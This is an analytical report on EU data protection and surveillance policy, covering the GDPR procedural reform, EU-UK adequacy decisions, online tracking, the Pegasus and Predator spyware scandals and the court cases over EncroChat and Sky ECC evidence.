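Groups that had campaigned for a procedural law for years became some of its sharpest critics. In a February letter published by EDRi (2025), civil society organisations warned the negotiators that some of the streamlining could cause "bureaucratic deadlock". In noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, from April, Schrems said the draft risked becoming "the biggest legislative mess" he had seen in a long time. noyb counted roughly ten types of procedure in the draft. The final text is not simple either, since the Vienna complaint could end with an early resolution in Vienna or Dublin, the simple procedure or the full one, even before anyone raises an objection.

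EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) responds to the June deal. It welcomes the deadlines and the new duty to issue a decision in every case, though it gives the deadline for regular cases as 12 months when the final text allows 15. It mainly objects that lead authorities keep too much discretion and that complainants remain onlookers in their own cases. Its criticism about documents is partly justified, because only the authorities can access the new electronic file and complainants receive the preliminary findings without the confidential parts.

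EDRi also feared that authorities could settle cases early without hearing from the people affected. This seems overstated, since the complainant can stop an early resolution by objecting. But silence counts as acceptance, so someone who overlooks the letter may lose the case without noticing.

Markéta Gregorová, who led the negotiations for Parliament, argued for the law in Greens/EFA's *GDPR* (2025), a statement released on the day of the final vote. She said it set "clear, enforceable deadlines", gave complainants and companies a voice throughout, and protected national laws that grant them further rights. She also said that endless cases against Big Tech were now "a thing of the past" and that early agreement between authorities would make enforcement faster and more consistent.

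MEPs evidently found this persuasive and passed the law by 533 votes to 43, with 68 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves targeted revision of certain procedural rules of GDPR regulation*. The word "clear" is fair, but "enforceable" overstates the case, since little happens to an authority that is late. Much will depend on funding. IAPP's *The make or break moment for EU data protection* reports that the Board broadly favoured the law's aims but cautioned that the new duties need to be properly funded. The Board will have to publish the average length of cases every year, which should eventually show whether they have become shorter.

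### Sending data outside the EU

When a company sends personal data out of the EU, the GDPR requires the protection to continue in the destination country. The easiest legal basis is an adequacy decision. The Commission examines the country's law, including its security services' access to data and the remedies people have against them, and decides whether the protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not necessarily identical. Companies can then send data there almost as freely as to another EU country. Without an adequacy decision, they usually rely on standard contract clauses and have to check that the destination country's law doesn't undermine them.

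European Sources Online dates Mildebrath's *EU-UK private-sector data flows after Brexit* to 9 April 2021. The Commission had published draft adequacy decisions for the UK that February, and a temporary arrangement in the trade agreement allowed data to keep flowing only until the end of June. The UK had copied the GDPR into its own law, so the rules for companies were nearly the same as before. The doubts were about surveillance by British intelligence agencies, data passing from the UK to third countries, and what a future government might change.

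The Commission adopted the decisions on 28 June 2021 but made them expire after four years, a limit it had never set for another country. The UK then changed its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Commission extended the decisions for six months to assess the changes, and in December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031. Companies can therefore still send personal data from the EU to the UK without extra safeguards.

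Mildebrath's shorter paper, *International transfers of personal data*, followed on 12 May 2021. That month Parliament passed a resolution on the Schrems II judgment that also called on the Commission to start legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. MEPs evidently saw data transfers and the GDPR's one-stop shop as part of the same problem.

### Online tracking and the Digital Omnibus

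Mildebrath's December 2022 briefing, *Unpacking 'commercial surveillance'*, is about online tracking. A website typically loads an advertising company's code, which stores an identifier in the visitor's browser. Phone apps can use an identifier built into the device. Because the company has code on many other sites and apps, it can link a person's visits into a profile, and advertisers can bid to show that person an advert while the page loads. The e-Privacy Directive generally requires consent to store or read the identifier, unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service. The GDPR governs what companies do with the personal data afterwards.

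Many of the largest companies in surveillance-based advertising have their European headquarters in Ireland, so complaints about tracking often go through the cross-border procedure. EDRi names this kind of advertising as one of the areas where weak enforcement has let powerful companies keep breaking the law.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could remove some tracking from the scope of the GDPR. Trackers usually label people with a number rather than a name. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person behind it, so some firms in the advertising chain could argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to them. A complaint against such a firm could fail at the outset, however strict the deadlines for handling it.

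noyb, EDRi and the ICCL criticised the planned changes to the GDPR in an open letter shortly before the proposal came out, as Agence Europe's *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens* reports. EDRi had warned in July 2025 that if the new procedural law disappointed, people might use it as an excuse to reopen the GDPR. The Commission reopened it four months later, before the procedural law had even appeared in the Official Journal.

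## Spyware and state surveillance

The GDPR mostly doesn't apply when a government hacks someone's phone. Police hacking comes under the Law Enforcement Directive, and hacking for national security is largely outside EU law. Mildebrath's 2022 Pegasus study and 2024 spyware briefing deal with this problem.

### What Pegasus does, and who used it

The Israeli company NSO Group makes the spyware Pegasus and says it sells only to intelligence agencies and law enforcement. According to the European Parliament's inquiry report (2023), an operator can install this kind of spyware remotely, even from another country, and it then disables the phone's protection mechanisms and security updates. Mildebrath (2022) writes in *Europe's PegasusGate* that Pegasus can extract text messages, calls, passwords, locations, information from apps, and recordings from the phone's microphone and camera.

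A traditional wiretap records conversations from the day it starts, while spyware can also collect years of stored messages. Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the attackers took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that national television broadcast doctored versions of them.

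Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, first found traces of Pegasus in 2015, but it became a worldwide scandal only in 2021. Hungary and Poland were the first EU governments implicated, after journalists uncovered its extensive use against opposition figures and government critics. Citizen Lab then reported large-scale hacking of Catalans, which implicated Spain. The study's claims about other countries are weaker. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands reportedly had Pegasus, but this doesn't show that they abused it, and Cyprus and Bulgaria may have been export countries. The Greek scandal mainly involved Predator, a rival product.

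### What the 2022 study recommended

In the study's summary, Mildebrath presents nearly every measure as something the EU "could" or "may" do. The milder options are to promote enforcement of privacy rights by regulators and individuals, and to clarify when states may use surveillance technology and work with private firms to do so. A "more determined approach" might add human rights checks to public procurement rules, make unlawfully obtained evidence inadmissible and open a debate on the limits of outsourcing intelligence work. The EU or its member states could also regulate the industry, "without driving it away or underground", and the EU could apply export controls more uniformly.

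Mildebrath comes closest to a recommendation in writing that it "appears beneficial" to broaden research to cyber-weapons in general. The summary also includes a call for consistent implementation and practical guidance, which Mildebrath attributes to civil society and regulators.

The options would work in different situations. Excluding unlawful evidence gives police a reason to follow the rules, because they want convictions, but it would have done little for Brejza, whose messages were aired on television. A procurement check could stop a purchase, but an agency might pass the check and misuse the software later.

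### Parliament's standards

Parliament set up the PEGA committee of inquiry in March 2022. On 15 June 2023 it adopted a recommendation based on the committee's work by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Spyware, MEPs call on Member States to regulate and justify use*. The recommendation is not binding.

Mildebrath's November 2024 briefing sets out the standards Parliament wanted for law enforcement's use of spyware. A judge would have to approve each operation in advance as necessary and proportionate to the investigation of a crime on a closed list. The list would include only serious crimes that pose a genuine threat to national security. Each approval would cover specific devices or accounts, and police would need a new approval to extend the operation.

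Once the operation was over, the authorities would have to notify the target and other people affected. They would have to delete irrelevant data, and delete the rest when the investigation ended. An independent body would review what they had done. Anyone affected, including people surveilled only indirectly, would have access to a remedy, and targets would get free technical help. Defendants could examine the evidence against them, and the state could not refuse just by invoking defence secrecy.

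Parliament also wanted spyware to carry a marker identifying the authority that used it. Its proposals would have allowed sales only of products designed to meet the standards, and banned "hacking as a service", in which the vendor supplies technical and operational support as well as the software.

### The national security label

Under the EU treaties, each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so Parliament based its standards on the EU's powers over judicial cooperation in criminal matters. The standards would bind police investigating a crime but hardly affect an intelligence service protecting the state. A government that wanted to hack an opposition campaign manager could call the manager a security threat and use its intelligence law. According to Mildebrath, the governments in the scandal had mostly relied on intelligence laws, so the standards might well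 not have applied to the cases that prompted them.

According to an endnote in the briefing, Parliament's list of crimes is so strict that police could use spyware only when a crime amounted, roughly, to a matter of national security. But genuine national security cases are outside the EU's powers. Read literally, the standards would prohibit spyware wherever the EU can regulate it and place no limits on it in almost all other cases.

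According to Mildebrath, the CJEU could arguably check "repeated and evident" misuse of the "national security" label. The court has defined national security only in outline, and the concept may leave room for different national views, but it would hardly cover targeting political opponents or minorities. If it did, governments would be free to conduct anti-democratic surveillance. Where misuse is that clear, the national law, and perhaps even the operation itself, would arguably come under EU law.

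EU data protection law arguably also applies when a state orders a telecoms provider to help install spyware, even for national security purposes, because the CJEU has reasoned similarly about orders to retain phone records. The same might be true when a spyware vendor keeps significant discretion over an operation. On vendors, Mildebrath gives the opposing view that outsourcing intelligence work is part of safeguarding national security and so outside the EU's powers.

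A government could make a similar objection to the abuse check, since deciding who threatens the state is central to the power the treaties leave it. The objection is less convincing when the target is a campaign manager than when the targets are Catalan separatists, because territorial integrity is a recognisable security interest. Anna Buchta, a senior official at the European Data Protection Supervisor, took a view close to Mildebrath's in The Record's *EU failure to rein in spyware reflects lack of political will*, saying CJEU case law suggested that governments could not treat national security as "a blank check".

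Even if Mildebrath is right, victims would struggle to benefit. They can't sue a national authority at the CJEU, so they depend on the Commission to bring infringement proceedings or a national court to refer a question. A single victim also can't easily show that misuse was repeated when the other cases are secret.

The ECtHR is more accessible, and the European Convention on Human Rights does cover national security surveillance, though states have some discretion over what their security requires. EU standards would not bind the court but might help it interpret the Convention. By November 2024, cases against Greece, Hungary and Poland had reached the court, and it had dismissed Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis's case because of a breach of confidentiality.

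### Greece, Spain, Hungary and Poland

| Country | Who approves security surveillance | Does the target find out? | Reform by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Two prosecutors | On request, after three years, if a panel agrees | New law, with gaps |
| Spain | One Supreme Court judge | No duty to notify | Announced, mostly unfinished |
| Hungary | Minister of Justice, for Pegasus | The law forbids notification | None that met Parliament's recommendations |
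| Poland | A court | No, but a draft law would require it within a year | Serious efforts, with the old laws still in force |

Approval by a judge is not a sufficient safeguard. The PEGA committee concluded that in Poland it merely gave political surveillance an appearance of legality. The draft Polish law would require courts to give reasons for approving requests as well as for refusing them, and would spread the work from one Warsaw court to eleven courts. In Spain, which Parliament considered fundamentally compliant, the main problem is seeking a remedy after surveillance. Everything the intelligence service does is automatically classified indefinitely, and at least 47 people who were allegedly targeted lack the information they need to seek one.

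Poland's Prosecutor General told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The figure does not show how many were political targets, and some may have been ordinary criminal suspects. In May 2024 the ECtHR ruled that Polish law lacked sufficient safeguards against excessive surveillance.

Hungary had amended its intelligence law 27 times in eight years without carrying out Parliament's recommendations.

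### Greek law, step by step

Under Law 5002/2022, which Greece adopted after its spyware scandal broke, authorities who want to read a journalist's messages can cite either a crime or national security as grounds.

A council of judges must approve surveillance when the grounds for it are a crime, as Parliament wanted. But the range of crimes is much too wide for Parliament's standards. The Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, complained that the bill covered all felonies and more than 50 misdemeanours. The journalist can later ask whether they were under surveillance, and ADAE can, under certain conditions, answer within 60 days.

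In Greece, when the authorities cite national security to justify monitoring a journalist, two prosecutors decide whether to approve it, one of them seconded to the intelligence service. The journalist must wait three years before asking a panel of three, two of them prosecutors, to reveal the surveillance. Panagiotis Mantzoufas, a professor of constitutional law, objected that those who approved the surveillance also decide whether to reveal it. A politician would be better protected, because the threat must be imminent and well substantiated, and the president of the Greek parliament must agree. Greece's human rights commission criticised this difference, but Mildebrath notes that many countries and the European Parliament's own standards give politicians special protection.

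The law has rules on deleting data in both situations. It also gives the intelligence service an internal audit unit, which Mildebrath doesn't count as independent oversight.

The law is closest to Parliament's standards in criminal cases, where the EU could enforce them, and furthest from them in national security cases, where it mostly could not. Officials who expect the judges to refuse a surveillance request have a reason to cite national security as the grounds.

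### EncroChat and evidence from hacked phones

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that many criminals used. On 1 April 2020 French investigators uploaded software that reached 32,477 of EncroChat's 66,134 users, according to Computer Weekly. The phones were registered in 122 countries, and only 380 of the affected users were in France. French authorities shared the data with other countries. By 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of almost €900 million, according to Lannier's *EncroChat* (2026).

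In the December note, Mildebrath (2022) described the trends in French, German and British courts and drew attention to new challenges before Europe's highest courts. Defendants argued that the investigations were flawed, that the authorities had broken the rules on sharing evidence across borders, and that they had disclosed too little about it. Most of the important European rulings came later.

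A German prosecutor had obtained the messages through a European Investigation Order, which one EU country uses to ask another for evidence. In Germany only a judge can order this kind of hacking, so a Berlin court asked the CJEU whether a prosecutor could make the request. In April 2024 the CJEU ruled that a prosecutor could, because France already held the data and a German prosecutor could have requested a similar transfer between two German cases. According to eucrim's summary of the ruling, the order did not require specific suspicion of each user unless national law did, and it did not matter that secrecy about the French technology prevented anyone from verifying the data, provided that the later trial was fair.

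Under that last condition, a national court may have to disregard evidence that defendants can't comment on effectively. The CJEU also held that France had to notify the countries where the phones were. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted EncroChat evidence in 2022, but the Berlin Regional Court has since ruled it inadmissible in a drugs case, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*.

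The ECtHR has not decided whether the hack itself respected human rights. In September 2024 it rejected a complaint against France because the two complainants, who had been prosecuted in the UK, had not first tried the French courts. Lannier doubts that foreigners could have been expected to find a remedy there, or that French judges would have heard them. In January 2025 France's highest criminal court held that the operation was not mass surveillance because it was limited to EncroChat users, though it was aimed at all of them.

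Courts now face the question of remedies in cases about Sky ECC, a similar network. A German court won't review what French police did in France, and French law gives someone on trial in Germany no clear way to challenge it in France. In September 2025 a French court asked the CJEU whether this was lawful. Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026), an account by the defence lawyers in the case, reports that France, Sweden and the Czech Republic oppose requiring a remedy in France, while Estonia and the Commission support it.

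The Advocate General, Andrea Biondi, has largely agreed with the defendants. According to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), he concluded that people on trial abroad should in principle have the same chance to challenge the interception as defendants in France. He did not say that the hack was unlawful or that courts must automatically exclude the messages. The CJEU often follows such opinions but has not ruled yet.

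One option in Mildebrath's 2022 study was a general EU rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence. The EU still has no such rule, but national courts have acted on their own. In October 2026 a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded Sky ECC messages because the defendants had no remedy in either country, as Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026) explains. The same month, Austria's Constitutional Court held that a disproportionate interference with fundamental rights can make foreign chat evidence unusable, according to APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), a press release from a lawyer in the proceedings.

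### The response by 2026

When Mildebrath's spyware briefing appeared, the Commission was reportedly working on minimum safeguards that would apply whatever the purpose of the surveillance. According to *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), it had still not proposed a spyware law by October 2026. By then the known targets included at least 18 EU officials and 10 MEPs. The EU's European Media Freedom Act of 2024 provides narrower protection, for devices that journalists and media companies use.

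One of the MEPs was Stelios Kouloglou, a substitute member of the PEGA committee. In July 2026 Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected his phone in October 2022 and March 2023, during the inquiry. EDRi's *Joint Statement* (2026) stresses that the researchers did not attribute the attack to any government and saw no indication that Greece was responsible. The marker that Parliament wanted in spyware is meant for unattributed attacks like this one, though a hostile foreign government would have no reason to buy a product that included it.

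In December 2024, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted a report the Council had requested on how to regulate spyware in line with human rights. The report is not binding, but Mildebrath had suggested that the European Court of Human Rights might use it to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, which would help in the national security cases that EU law barely covers.

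On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, which sold Predator, and three other executives linked to the company. These were the first criminal convictions of this kind in Europe. The sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance. Rijtano found that victims in Spain and Hungary still could not get basic information and that the Polish investigations were moving slowly. In Italy, where activists were targeted with another Israeli product, the parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence concluded that the surveillance was lawful.

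### A ban or regulated use

EDRi's *Spyware position paper* (2025) calls for a total ban on spyware and the trade in it. One reason for a ban is how much spyware collects. Buchta said it could not be compared to traditional interception, and David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the PEGA committee that software like Pegasus would not meet the requirements of international human rights law. The other reason is that safeguards depend on the good faith of the governments that use the software, which was lacking in Poland and Hungary.

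Supporters of regulated use emphasise what investigators need. The European Parliament accepted that fighting serious crime and terrorism was critically important, according to its official summary, and wanted vendors to sell spyware only to public authorities on a closed list. EncroChat is probably the supporters' best evidence, because a conventional wiretap would have yielded little from encrypted phones. It also shows the risk of such hacking, since the police hacked thousands of people without suspecting each of them individually.

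A ban on intelligence services using spyware would face the same treaty limit as Parliament's standards. The EU has more power over what companies sell on its market, and a sales ban would apply whether a government called its target a criminal or a security threat. That makes a sales ban more promising than another set of rules for police alone, though states could still develop their own tools or buy them elsewhere. Buchta said in 2024 that no general ban was under discussion because many governments wanted to keep using spyware.
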